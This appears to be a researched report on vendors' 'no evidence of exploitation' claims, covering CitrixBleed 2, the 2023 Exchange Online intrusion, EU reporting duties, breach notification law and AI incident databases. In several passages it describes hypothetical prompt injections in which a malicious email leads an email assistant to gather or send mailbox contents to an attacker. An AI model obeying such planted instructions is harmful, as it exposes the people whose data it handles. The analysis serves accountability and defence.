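Many companies use NetScaler, a Citrix product, to let employees log in from outside the office. On 17 June 2025 Citrix announced a flaw in it, CVE-2025-5777, and released a fix. The flaw let an outsider read parts of the device's memory. Help Net Security's *CitrixBleed 2 might be actively exploited (CVE-2025-5777)* explains that this memory could contain session tokens, the codes that keep a user logged in. An attacker with a token could take over an employee's session without a password. The researcher Kevin Beaumont named the flaw CitrixBleed 2, after a similar flaw from 2023.

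On 26 June, Shetty (2025) wrote in a Citrix blog post, *NetScaler Critical Security Updates for CVE-2025-6543 and CVE-2025-5777*, that there was currently "no evidence to suggest exploitation" of the flaw. In the same post, Citrix acknowledged attacks on a second NetScaler flaw, so it was willing to admit exploitation when it knew of some.

Attackers had in fact been trying CitrixBleed 2 for at least three days. GreyNoise, a security company, runs decoy devices across the internet, some of which imitate NetScaler. According to Stone (2025), the decoys received the first attempts on 23 June. These came from addresses in China and specifically targeted the imitation NetScalers. GreyNoise did not recognise the attempts at the time. On 7 July, three days after a proof of concept became public, it wrote a rule to identify the attack and applied it to stored traffic.

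Other outsiders also reported attacks. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-5777, CVE-2025-6543*, the security company ReliaQuest reported on 26 June, with medium confidence, that attackers were exploiting the flaw, and on 7 July Beaumont dated exploitation to mid-June.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | Citrix announces the flaw and the fix |
| 23 June | GreyNoise's decoys receive the first attempts, which nobody recognises yet |
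| 26 June | Citrix states that there is no evidence of exploitation; ReliaQuest reports probable attacks |
| 4 July | A proof of concept becomes public |
| 7 July | GreyNoise starts to identify the attacks; Beaumont reports exploitation since mid-June |
| 9 July | CISA contacts GreyNoise to confirm the activity |
| 10 July | CISA adds the flaw to KEV |
| 11 July | Citrix updates its post |

Citrix may have been telling the truth on 26 June about what it knew. Another company had stored evidence of attempts, but nobody had recognised it. Citrix also had little chance of finding attacks itself, because the flaw affected only devices that customers managed. Those customers could easily have missed attacks too. Help Net Security's *Check for CitrixBleed 2 exploitation even if you patched quickly! (CVE-2025-5777)* (2025) reports Beaumont's warning that NetScaler's default logs could not show whether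 anyone had used the flaw, so customers needed to check their firewall logs. If most customers relied on the default logs, Citrix would have received few reports however many attacks succeeded.

Citrix's advice may have made past attacks harder to find. The company told customers to end all active sessions after installing the fix, which would lock out an intruder with a stolen token. When asked whether administrators should first export the session list to look for suspicious activity, Citrix recommended against it without giving a reason.

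In its 11 July update, Citrix defended its earlier statement more than it corrected it. Citrix stated that there was no evidence of exploitation when it announced the flaw, then reported that CISA had added the flaw to KEV. GreyNoise's records are consistent with the first part, since its earliest sighting came six days after the announcement. But Citrix did not say when it learned of the attacks or whether it had found any itself. It also left the sentence from 26 June, including the word "currently", in the post.

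GreyNoise saw attempts on decoys, which do not prove that anyone stole data from a real company. The KEV entry, as reproduced by GCVE, goes further and records known use of the flaw in ransomware campaigns. It gave federal agencies until 11 July to act, one day after the listing. CISA also seems to apply its definition of exploitation loosely, because it listed the flaw even though an attacker can use it to read a device's memory without running malicious code. That matters for AI products, since a prompt injection such as EchoLeak can also steal data without malicious code in the usual sense.

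### The 2023 Exchange Online intrusion

CitrixBleed 2 affected devices that customers ran. Two years earlier, attackers had exploited a flaw in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, which is much more like a hosted AI assistant. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body of officials and industry experts, questioned Microsoft, the intrusion's victims and Microsoft's competitors, so its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is unusually detailed.

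A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which the board linked to the Chinese government, had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. The group could use it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens meant it also worked for business and government email. In May and June 2023, the group read mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

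The State Department noticed the attack on 15 and 16 June, though Microsoft had not, because the department had paid for a premium licence that included a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to each mailbox. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual entries in that log. Few if any of the other victims had the same licence. Even organisations with the log might have missed the attack, because few studied the log closely, and the State Department's alert had produced false alarms before.

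CISA later tested the log by imitating the way the attackers had copied emails, although it could not forge a token without the stolen key. It concluded that the attackers could not have avoided leaving entries in MailItemsAccessed. A customer that had the log and knew what to look for was therefore likely to detect the theft, while a customer without the log had almost no chance.

Victims could not get the missing evidence afterwards. When the Commerce Department asked for its logs, Microsoft turned on premium logging, but this recorded only new activity. Microsoft had never collected the older data for customers without the licence. It shared parts of another log, but the board found that the gaps hampered Commerce's assessment. The British victims did not have the premium log either, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had trouble verifying what Microsoft told it about earlier attacks.

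Microsoft itself had a good way to find victims once it knew about the key. After it revoked the key, its own systems no longer signed anything with it, so any token signed with it had to be a forgery. The signature was a fixed trace, like the abnormal code path that GitHub searched for in 2026, and Microsoft was confident that it had identified everyone the group had targeted.

Several early findings changed as the investigation went on. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the attackers had taken its data on 21 June, but logs later showed access from 6 June. It first reported three affected accounts to the British agency, then found more victims. It dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but the board heard that the attack might have begun earlier, because logs were typically kept for 30 days. Thirty days before the State Department's report was 17 May, so the published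 start was suspiciously close to when the logs would have begun. Microsoft also had other evidence for the date, because the attackers had set up the servers they used at about that time.

The longest-lasting error concerned how the group had obtained the key. On 6 September 2023, Microsoft wrote in a post that its investigation had found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails, and that the attackers had probably taken it from there. Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised it had found no crash dump containing the key. It told the board this in November but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

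Microsoft had told the board that the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft had found the cause could not properly judge whether its cloud was safe. When the board asked about a correction, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would reveal privileged legal advice. The false statement was about the cause, but customers were no more able to check it than a statement about whether exploitation had happened. Without the board's questions, they might have waited even longer for the correction.

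The board recommended that cloud companies give customers logs of all access to their business data at no extra charge and keep those logs for at least six months. It also recommended that they promptly correct significant errors and say at the start of an investigation what they do not know. A vendor that followed the last recommendation and had only 30 days of logs would report "no evidence of exploitation" only if it also said that it did not know whether the flaw had been exploited earlier.

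Both cases are well known because the vendor's first account turned out to be wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such accounts are wrong. Researchers could estimate this by collecting every advisory from one year that denied exploitation and counting how many of the flaws later appeared in KEV. The count would be too low because KEV omits attacks that nobody reports. It would be least reliable for hosted products, where a false denial is also hardest to expose.

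### The European duty to report

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software products. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products since 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives the legal definition of active exploitation. A vulnerability is actively exploited if reliable evidence shows that an attacker "has exploited it" on a system without the owner's permission. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares this definition with the US definition of "known exploited" vulnerabilities. Both require reliable evidence, but the European one does not mention malicious code, so data theft by prompt injection fits it more easily. However, its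 wording, "has exploited", suggests that a failed attempt would not be enough.

The manufacturer has to report in three stages:

- Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, it sends an early warning that names the product.
- Within 72 hours, it describes the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and any protective measures.
- Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, it sends a final report on the flaw's severity and impact, with any information it has about the attacker.

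The reports go through a single online platform. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, they go to the national security response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment and, except in rare cases, to ENISA at the same time. The national team passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, but it can delay this if sharing the information would create a security risk.

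Customers are not on that list of recipients. ENISA will add fixed vulnerabilities to a public European database and report on trends every two years, and national teams can inform the public if necessary. But a company can't simply look up whether its AI vendor has reported an attack.

The duty also depends on what the manufacturer knows. Article 14, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), covers exploitation that the manufacturer "becomes aware of". The law firm Addleshaw Goddard writes that manufacturers do not have to search their older products for exploitation, although a customer's complaint or a news story can start the reporting period. A manufacturer that knew of an attack before 11 September does not have to report it.

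The Act therefore makes it riskier for a manufacturer to hide an attack it knows about. If it reported exploitation and then announced that it was unaware of any, the authorities would have proof that the announcement was false. But the manufacturer has little reason to search harder, because a thorough search might turn up something it would have to report within a day. ENISA's list of fields for the vulnerability reporting form does not include when exploitation began or which records the manufacturer searched, so even the authorities may be unable to tell from a report how many earlier attacks the manufacturer could have missed.

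### Does the duty cover hosted AI?

Many AI products are probably at least partly outside the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). The Act covers processing on a manufacturer's servers only if the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing, and the manufacturer designed the software or had someone design it on its behalf. The recitals give the example of a mobile app that needs a database run by the same company. They place cloud services sold as services, including software as a service, under a separate EU directive on network security.

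The Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), software that a provider runs remotely for its users is regularly out of scope. An AI assistant that people use only through a web browser would probably be out of scope too.

If the same vendor also offers a phone app that sends each question to its servers, those servers may count as part of a product because the app needs them to work. The vendor might then have to report an attack through the app, even though it would not have to report the same attack through the website. Apple Intelligence, whose smaller model runs on the user's own device, and coding assistants that users install as extensions are clearer cases for coverage.

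The Act's reporting duty may not cover a model that an app gets from another company, because the Act excludes cloud services developed outside the responsibility of the product's manufacturer. For example, a small firm might sell a travel app that sends users' questions to a large AI company's model. The firm may have to report an attack on its app, but the model's servers would probably not count as part of its product. The AI company would hold most of the evidence and might have no duty to report under this Act.

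### Can people report flaws to AI vendors?

Coordinated disclosure works only if the vendor accepts reports. Piao and colleagues studied 264 companies from Gartner's lists that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They looked for each company's disclosure policy or security contact on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines, and found neither for 96 companies (36 percent). Some of these may have had a channel the search missed, but a researcher or customer with something to report would probably have missed it too.

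Only 8 percent of model providers had no channel, compared with 68 percent of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find such platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot.

A company with no channel for reporting exploitation can truthfully say that it knows of none, partly because it has made reporting difficult. A customer who found a suspicious email and a matching web log might send them to a general support address, where nobody recognises what they mean.

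The researchers then read the policies of the 48 companies that mentioned AI flaws and recorded which types each policy accepted. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of the 14 mentions of it in these policies (71 percent). Even if each of the 10 came from a different company, those companies would make up only about 4 percent of the full sample.

The other 96 percent may still accept reports of prompt injection, since many policies accept any flaw that exposes data, whatever the cause. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run code on a user's computer, although its policy did not mention AI flaws. Piao and colleagues studied companies' written policies, which can differ from what the companies do.

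Jailbreaks were in scope less often, in only 3 of 11 mentions. Google's reasons for excluding them included that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Both may be good reasons not to pay a bounty, but a vendor that does not treat jailbreaks as vulnerabilities may never investigate whether people used a particular one to cause harm.

Piao and colleagues also note that many AI applications run on another company's model. A researcher who gets a travel app to reveal private data may not know which company supplies the model, or which of the two companies could fix the flaw. They recommend that application companies either forward such reports or publish which models they use. Knowing which model each application uses would also help investigators look for past attacks, since a flaw in a model could affect every application built on it.

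The researchers looked for 15 policy elements, none of which concerned past exploitation. Their study therefore cannot show how many vendors check their old records after receiving a report, or how many tell the finder what they found.

### Flaws fixed on the vendor's servers

A flaw also needs a CVE number before it can appear in KEV, and EPSS scores only flaws that have one. Vendors often assign these numbers to flaws in their own products. They have a practical reason to do this for software that customers install, because administrators use the number to find the right patch. Customers have nothing to install when a vendor fixes a hosted service, and the Cyber Safety Review Board found that cloud companies did not always publish a number.

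The board recommended that vendors assign a number to every vulnerability, including the flaw in Microsoft's token checks. It argued that customers need to know how often a service has had serious flaws when deciding whom to trust with their data. A reasonable objection is that administrators already struggle with long lists of flaws, and thousands of entries that require no action would make the urgent ones harder to find. Vendors could mostly solve this problem by tagging such entries, as the EchoLeak record does with "exclusively hosted service", so that administrators can filter them out.

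The policy that Microsoft announced later in 2024 covers only critical flaws, so EchoLeak received a CVE number but the gap in Copilot's audit log did not.

Even if a flaw in a hosted AI product has a CVE number, a search of CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog would probably not find it, whether or not anyone had exploited it. CISA lists flaws so that agencies will fix them, but the vendor has usually fixed a hosted flaw before it becomes public. If the vendor later found that someone had exploited the flaw, CISA would still have no patch to tell agencies to install.

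## What does breach notification law require when the evidence is missing?

Breach notification laws require organizations to warn people whose data may have reached the wrong hands, and a related US rule requires companies to warn investors. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty starts when a manufacturer learns of an attack, but under most breach laws the duty depends on what happened to the data, which makes them hard to apply when nobody knows.

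In an invented case, a company listed on a US stock exchange sells an assistant that reads email. A researcher reports that a malicious email could make the assistant send the contents of the recipient's mailbox to a stranger. The flaw was open for 120 days before the company fixed it. The company has logs for only the last 30 of those days, and a search of them finds nothing except the researcher's own tests. If one theft occurred during the 120 days, a search as good as the one in the earlier calculation had a 14 percent chance of finding it.

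Three customers want to know whether they must notify anyone: Dana's building firm in Ireland, a medical clinic in Ohio, and an accountancy firm with clients in Florida and California.

### The EU's 72-hour rule

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. Dana's employer is the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data. The vendor is the "processor", which handles the data for the employer.

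A controller must report a breach to the national data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people at risk, but it must be able to demonstrate that this is the case. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people concerned. It must document every breach, including those it does not report, so that the authority can check its decisions. The vendor only has to tell the controller, so in this case the building firm would have to notify the authority even though the vendor holds most of the evidence.

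The firm may not have had a breach at all, because the definition requires the security failure to have had a consequence, and a flaw that nobody used had none. Leaving the flaw open might still violate the GDPR's separate duty to keep data secure, but that duty does not require notifying anyone.

The 72 hours begin when the controller becomes aware of a breach. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, says in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) that a controller is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The controller may first investigate briefly to find out. The researcher's report would probably not start the 72 hours, because it showed only that data could leave.

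The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2021) deal more directly with logs. In the first of their 18 invented incidents, ransomware encrypts a company's files, but the company quickly restores them from a backup. Its logs of all the data that left its network show that the attacker took nothing. The company has to document the breach but not report it. The EDPB adds that companies investigating ransomware should consider whether data could have left without a trace in the logs.

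The law firm Manatt's *EDPB's New Breach Guidelines Present Additional Challenges for Legal & Security Professionals* notes that a company without sufficient logs may have to assume that someone accessed the data, even with no forensic evidence of it. A legal summary on JD Supra suggests that the company probably cannot wait until it finishes investigating to report the breach. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on data breach notification examples*, the EDPB's draft recommended copying all logs to a central server and possibly signing or time-stamping each entry, which would help make the log tamper-evident.

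Lawyers could disagree about whether this advice applies to the building firm. A ransomware victim knows that someone broke in and is unsure only how far the intruder got, whereas the building firm does not know whether anyone broke in at all. The firm could argue that it never reaches the risk assessment, so it has nothing to assume. A critic could reply that a vendor would then benefit from having deleted the evidence. The firm's argument fits the definition better, but the firm would be wise to record its reasons, including the 90 days without logs, in case a theft is discovered later.

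In 2020, Ireland's Data Protection Commission dealt with a case involving a software flaw and incomplete logs. A bug in Twitter's Android app had made some users' protected tweets public when they changed their email address. A researcher reported it through Twitter's bug bounty in December 2018. Twitter traced the bug to a code change in November 2014, but its logs let it identify affected users only from September 2017 onwards. It counted 88,726 affected users in Europe for that later period.

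The commission fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting the breach late and documenting it inadequately, not for the gap in the logs. Twitter's Irish company was the controller, and its US parent, the processor, was slow to tell it about the bug. The commission decided the Irish company should have known several days earlier than it did, so a customer may be unable to excuse a late report by blaming its vendor. The case was simpler than the building firm's in one respect, because the bug itself published the tweets without any action by an attacker.

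### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The 72-hour deadline and the current threshold still apply, but the EU is considering changes to both. The European Commission has proposed that controllers report only breaches "likely to result in a high risk", and within 96 hours (LexBlog, 2025). The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of the governments' position, kept both changes and the duty to document every breach.

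The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) confirms that it includes the 96-hour deadline. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), Parliament probably won't settle its own position until February 2027. Parliament and the governments then have to agree on a final text.

The higher threshold would matter most when evidence is missing. Suppose the building firm knows that an attacker got into its mailboxes but doesn't know what the attacker read. Today it must report the breach unless it can show that the risk is unlikely, which it may be unable to do. Under the proposal, it would have to report only if a high risk was likely, and it might be unable to show that either, so breaches like this would often go unreported.

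Under the June draft, the EDPB would prepare lists of circumstances in which a high risk is or isn't likely. It could use them to settle whether a gap in the logs counts towards a high risk.

### HIPAA's presumption

HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health records, is more explicit about doubt. It covers most health providers and insurers, as well as contractors that handle patient data for them. For the Ohio clinic, the assistant's vendor is one of these contractors. If someone acquires, accesses, uses or discloses patient data in a way that HIPAA's privacy rules do not permit, the law presumes a breach. The clinic can rebut this only with a risk assessment that shows a low probability that the data was compromised. The assessment must cover at least four factors:

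- the kind of data involved, and how easily it could identify patients
- who used the data or received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the clinic has reduced the risk, for example by getting a reliable assurance that the recipient destroyed the data

The clinic has the burden of proof. If it cannot meet that burden, it must notify the patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering the breach. It must also notify the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and must do so within the same period if the breach affects 500 or more people. The 60 days start when the clinic would have known of the breach by exercising reasonable diligence, so failing to investigate does not delay the deadline.

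HHS introduced the presumption in 2013. Its 2009 rule had required organisations to notify patients only if an incident posed a significant risk of financial, reputational or other harm. HHS thought some organisations had read this as a higher threshold than it intended.

HHS explained the third factor with the example of a stolen laptop that the owner recovers. If a forensic examination shows that nobody opened the patient files, the owner may conclude that nobody acquired the data, although the thief had the opportunity. The clinic cannot draw that conclusion about the first 90 days of the exposure window, because nothing is left to examine.

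But the presumption applies only after an impermissible use or disclosure, and the clinic could argue that it knows of none. In HHS's example a thief had the laptop, whereas the clinic has learned only that a theft was possible. A patient's lawyer might answer that the clinic connected its mailboxes to an assistant that would have given their contents to anyone who sent the right email, so the clinic should have to prove that nobody sent one. The wording favours the clinic, because having to prove that a use or disclosure was not a breach presupposes that a use or disclosure took place.

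If the presumption did apply, the clinic would struggle to rebut it. HIPAA sets no numerical threshold for "low probability", but the clinic could hardly claim that such a weak search had lowered the probability much. It would need other evidence, such as its own records of outgoing web traffic or a check of its mailboxes for malicious emails.

### Access and acquisition in US states

Every US state also has its own breach notification law. Some apply when an intruder gains access to personal information, and others apply only when the intruder acquires it. Florida's law defines a breach as unauthorised access to electronic data containing personal information. California's requires unauthorised acquisition that compromises the data's security, confidentiality or integrity.

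Suppose a malicious email makes the accountancy firm's assistant gather a client's tax documents, but a filter blocks the request that would have sent them to the attacker. In California, the firm would have a good argument that nobody acquired the documents. In Florida, lawyers could disagree about whether anyone had unauthorised access. The assistant had permission to read the mailbox, and no outsider saw the contents, but it collected the documents on an outsider's instructions. Legislators wrote these laws with human intruders in mind, so the laws don't clearly cover this case.

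The firm must notify people if it reasonably believes that an intruder accessed their information (Florida) or acquired it (California). If a search finds nothing, the firm has no particular reason to believe either, so it probably would not have to notify anyone. The same would be true if the vendor had kept no logs. Under these laws, missing evidence usually helps the organisation that would otherwise have to send the notices.

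The laws also cover only certain kinds of information, such as a name together with a Social Security number or medical details. An accountant's mailbox probably contains plenty of this information, but the firm would have to search the mailbox to find out whose it is. Both states generally allow 30 days to notify individuals, which leaves little time for the search.

Florida, unlike California, does not require a firm to notify individuals if it investigates, consults law enforcement and reasonably concludes that the breach has not caused and probably will not cause identity theft or other financial harm. The firm must put this conclusion in writing, keep it for five years and send it to the state within 30 days. A regulator can then at least read how the firm dealt with the missing 90 days.

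### What listed companies must tell investors

In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, required listed companies to report material cybersecurity incidents. Something is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A company must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material. If it is, the company has four business days from that decision to report it under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing major events.

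The SEC defines an incident broadly, as an unauthorised occurrence that jeopardises a company's information systems or the information in them. When it adopted the rule, it said that accidentally exposed customer data could qualify even if nobody had confirmed malicious activity. The assistant's vendor may therefore have had an incident under the SEC's rule even though its customers had no breach under the other rules. But the vendor would have to report the flaw only if it was material, and a fixed flaw with no known victims usually would not be. The flaw might be material if the assistant was the vendor's main product and large customers were threatening to leave.

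ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC cybersecurity rules* counts 80 cybersecurity incident reports on Form 8-K between December 2023 and early 2025, only 26 of them under Item 1.05.

A company with nothing to report can still be penalized for what it chooses to say. On 22 October 2024, the SEC announced settlements with four technology companies over their descriptions of intrusions. All four were victims of the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers probably working for the Russian government hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. The companies paid penalties without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

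| Company | What it told investors | What the SEC found | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Described cyber risks as hypothetical | It knew of two intrusions in which attackers had taken gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya | An intruder had accessed a "limited number" of emails | It knew that the intruder had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
| Check Point | Described intrusions and their risks in generic terms | It knew that it had been a victim | $995,000 |
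| Mimecast | Disclosed the attack | It left out what kind of code the intruder had stolen and how many encrypted credentials the intruder had accessed | $990,000 |

Avaya came closest to a no-exploitation claim when it told investors that there was no current evidence of unauthorised access to its other internal systems. The statement was misleading because of what Avaya already knew, not because it had searched poorly. The assistant's vendor, by contrast, is not hiding any theft it knows of.

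The Unisys case is more relevant to missing logs. The SEC cited gaps in the company's investigation that kept it from learning the full extent of the intrusions, and treated those gaps as part of what made the risk important to investors. By the same reasoning, a vendor that told investors "We investigated and found no evidence of exploitation" without mentioning the missing 90 days of logs might mislead them, if the flaw was serious enough to matter to them. Shareholders made a similar complaint about Alphabet's silence on the Google+ bug.

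After settling, Check Point said its own investigation had found no evidence that the intruder accessed customer data, code or other sensitive information. Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented from the settlements. They argued that the commission was judging the companies with hindsight and penalising them for leaving out details that did not matter to investors. Both had opposed the 2023 rule, as LexBlog notes.

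The SEC's most prominent case of this kind, which it brought against SolarWinds itself in 2023, has since ended. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025 after a change of leadership. The four settlements still stand. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* (2026) reported in January that lawyers still expected the agency to scrutinise what companies say about cybersecurity.

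Five banking and securities trade associations asked the SEC in April 2026 to repeal the reporting rule, Item 1.05, or narrow it significantly (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). Thomson Reuters' *SEC’s Atkins says no-action policy shift yields few proxy season disruptions* reported that the SEC planned to propose wider disclosure reforms in the fall. Companies' duties would not change until the SEC adopted a final rule.

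Misleading statements would still be illegal if Item 1.05 were repealed. The October 2024 cases relied on older rules against misleading investors, which apply whether or not a company had to report the incident.

### How one log entry changes the answer

In the case as described, none of these laws clearly requires anyone to send a notice. The customers' contracts with the vendor might require one, since companies can agree to report suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones. A single log entry could change the legal position, even if it did not prove a theft.

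| Law | The search finds nothing | The assistant gathered mail for an attacker, but a filter blocked the request | The assistant contacted the attacker's site, but the log does not show what it sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (building firm) | Probably no notice, but lawyers could disagree | No notice if the firm can show that the risk is unlikely | Notice to the authority, unless the firm can show that the risk is unlikely |
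| HIPAA (clinic) | Probably no notice, but lawyers could disagree | Probably no notice, because nobody received the data | Notice, unless the clinic shows a low probability of compromise |
| Florida (accountancy firm) | Probably no notice | Lawyers could disagree about whether this is "access" | Probably notice, if the mailbox held the kinds of data covered |
| California (accountancy firm) | Probably no notice | Probably no notice | Probably notice, on the same condition |
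| SEC (vendor) | Report only if material | Report only if material | Report only if material |

The last column shows why a log's contents matter as well as its length. A vendor that records only the names of the sites its assistant contacts could learn enough to trigger a duty to notify, but not enough to show that the duty doesn't apply.

### Should the law presume a breach?

HIPAA's presumption does not clearly cover a flaw with no known victim. Legislators could extend it by requiring notice whenever a serious flaw exposed personal data, unless the vendor can show that exploitation was unlikely.

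The main argument for this presumption is that it would reward vendors for keeping logs. Suppose two vendors each have 100 serious flaws, and attackers exploit 5 of them at each vendor. If the law requires notice only when there is evidence of theft, a vendor with complete logs and a perfect search will send notices about 5 flaws. A vendor that deletes its logs every day will send almost none, and its customers may think its product is safer. Under the presumption, the first vendor would still send notices about 5 flaws, but the second would have to send them about all 100, which would give it a strong reason to keep better records.

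A presumption would also put the burden of proof on the vendor, which is best able to meet it. Customers cannot search a hosted assistant's records or decide how long the vendor keeps them.

The first objection is that most of the notices would be needless. In this example, 95 of the second vendor's 100 notices would be about data that nobody stole. People who receive many warnings may ignore the one that matters, and those who take every warning seriously will waste time changing passwords and watching their bank accounts. European regulators seem to share some of this concern. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor backed the higher reporting threshold and the longer deadline in February 2026.

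The second objection is that vendors would store more personal data, because keeping every conversation for a long time would be the surest way to rebut the presumption. The presumption would also work against customers that had chosen zero data retention. A law firm that asked its vendor to store nothing, in order to protect its clients, would receive a notice after every serious flaw because there would be no records to rebut the presumption.

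Both objections are weaker if the presumption applies only between a vendor and its business customers. The vendor would tell the building firm, the clinic and the accountancy firm that it could not rule out exploitation during the first 90 days, and describe what an attack would have looked like. Each customer could then search its own mailboxes and web logs before deciding whether to alarm anyone else. Vendors could also meet much of the burden by logging the addresses their assistants contacted instead of storing full conversations.

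## What do AI incident databases and AI reporting laws record?

Breach notices go to regulators and the people affected, so they don't form a public record of attacks on AI products. CISA's KEV catalogue is public, but it rarely lists flaws in hosted products. Journalists and researchers who want to know how frequently attackers exploit AI flaws therefore often turn to AI incident databases. The European Union, California and New York have also passed laws that require some AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities.

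Most of these databases and laws are about harm. They have no obvious place for a flaw that may have caused harm without anyone noticing.

### Five databases

Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether each one describes a new incident, a known incident or neither. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in stories they come across in the news, so a theft that nobody has written about is unlikely to reach the database.

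The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is almost entirely automated. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. Models also write each entry's title and summary.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a repository that independent researchers compile by hand. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, collects failures and vulnerabilities that users submit. ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems and accepts reports of attacks.

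A flaw that nobody has exploited can have a different label in each of three databases. It could count as an incident in AIAAIC, whose definition, as quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), covers events that only potentially cause harm. It would be classed as a hazard in the OECD monitor and as an issue in the AI Incident Database.

| Database | Who enters cases | Sources | What qualifies | A flaw with no known harm | Does anyone check a vendor's denial? |
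|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Contributors submit, editors decide | Mostly news, some research papers, court filings and social media posts | Alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system | An "issue" | No, editors record what sources allege or establish |
| OECD monitor | Language models | News articles | An event in which AI leads to harm, or plausibly could | A "hazard" | No, the OECD does not verify the articles |
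| AIAAIC | Independent researchers | Public sources | A sudden public event that "causes or potentially causes harm" | Can be an incident | Longpre and colleagues describe no such check |
| AVID | Users | Users' reports | An AI failure, vulnerability or harm | A vulnerability, which is enough for an entry | Longpre and colleagues describe no such check |
| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE, partly from outside reports | Reports on any company's systems | An attack on an AI system, or a technique for one | Can appear as a technique | Longpre and colleagues describe no such check |

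The AI Incident Database has the most detailed rules for flaws. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to treat a vulnerability report as an issue unless attackers have used the weakness or a real target has come close to harm. An attempted attack can count as near harm if something outside the AI system prevented the damage, but usually not if a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

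If a malicious email made Dana's assistant prepare a payment to a thief and a bank employee stopped it, that would be an incident. If the assistant's own filter had blocked the payment, editors would probably leave the case out. But the blocked attempt would still prove that attackers knew about the flaw, which Dana's employer and the vendor's other customers would want to know.

The guide defines an issue as a harm that "has yet to occur or be detected", so editors can use the label without claiming that nobody exploited the flaw. Another page of the AI Incident Database gives the example of research showing that small changes to street signs could fool image recognition software, which was not an incident because "The vulnerability has yet to be exploited." That wording is less precise, since the researchers had shown that the attack was possible but could hardly have known that nobody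 had tried it. Atherton and McGregor also warn that a lack of records is not evidence that a sector or country has had no incidents, and the same is true of a single product.

### Incident 1218

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* covers the gap in Copilot's audit log that Zack Korman found in 2025. Its title is "Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry", and its only source is Korman's article for Pistachio. "Allegedly" is reasonable for a claim with one source, though Microsoft had accepted the report, rated the flaw and fixed it.

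The AI Incident Database lists two broad groups as harmed parties: Copilot's business customers, and organisations that rely on audit logs for compliance and security. Korman's article does not identify any company whose log was missing an entry, or any employee who used the gap to read files secretly.

Under the current guide, editors could reasonably have called this an issue, since Korman's article reported a vulnerability with no known attack. Listing it as an incident also seems fair, because the gap probably did damage without any attacker by leaving holes in logs that some customers need to meet legal duties. But anyone who counted the database's security incidents as attacks would include this one, even though nobody has shown that an attack happened.

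The database would also probably not record a bare statement from Microsoft that nobody had exploited the vulnerability. Editors can attach a company's response to an incident, but the guide defines a response as a concrete action, such as a fix, an investigation or a refund.

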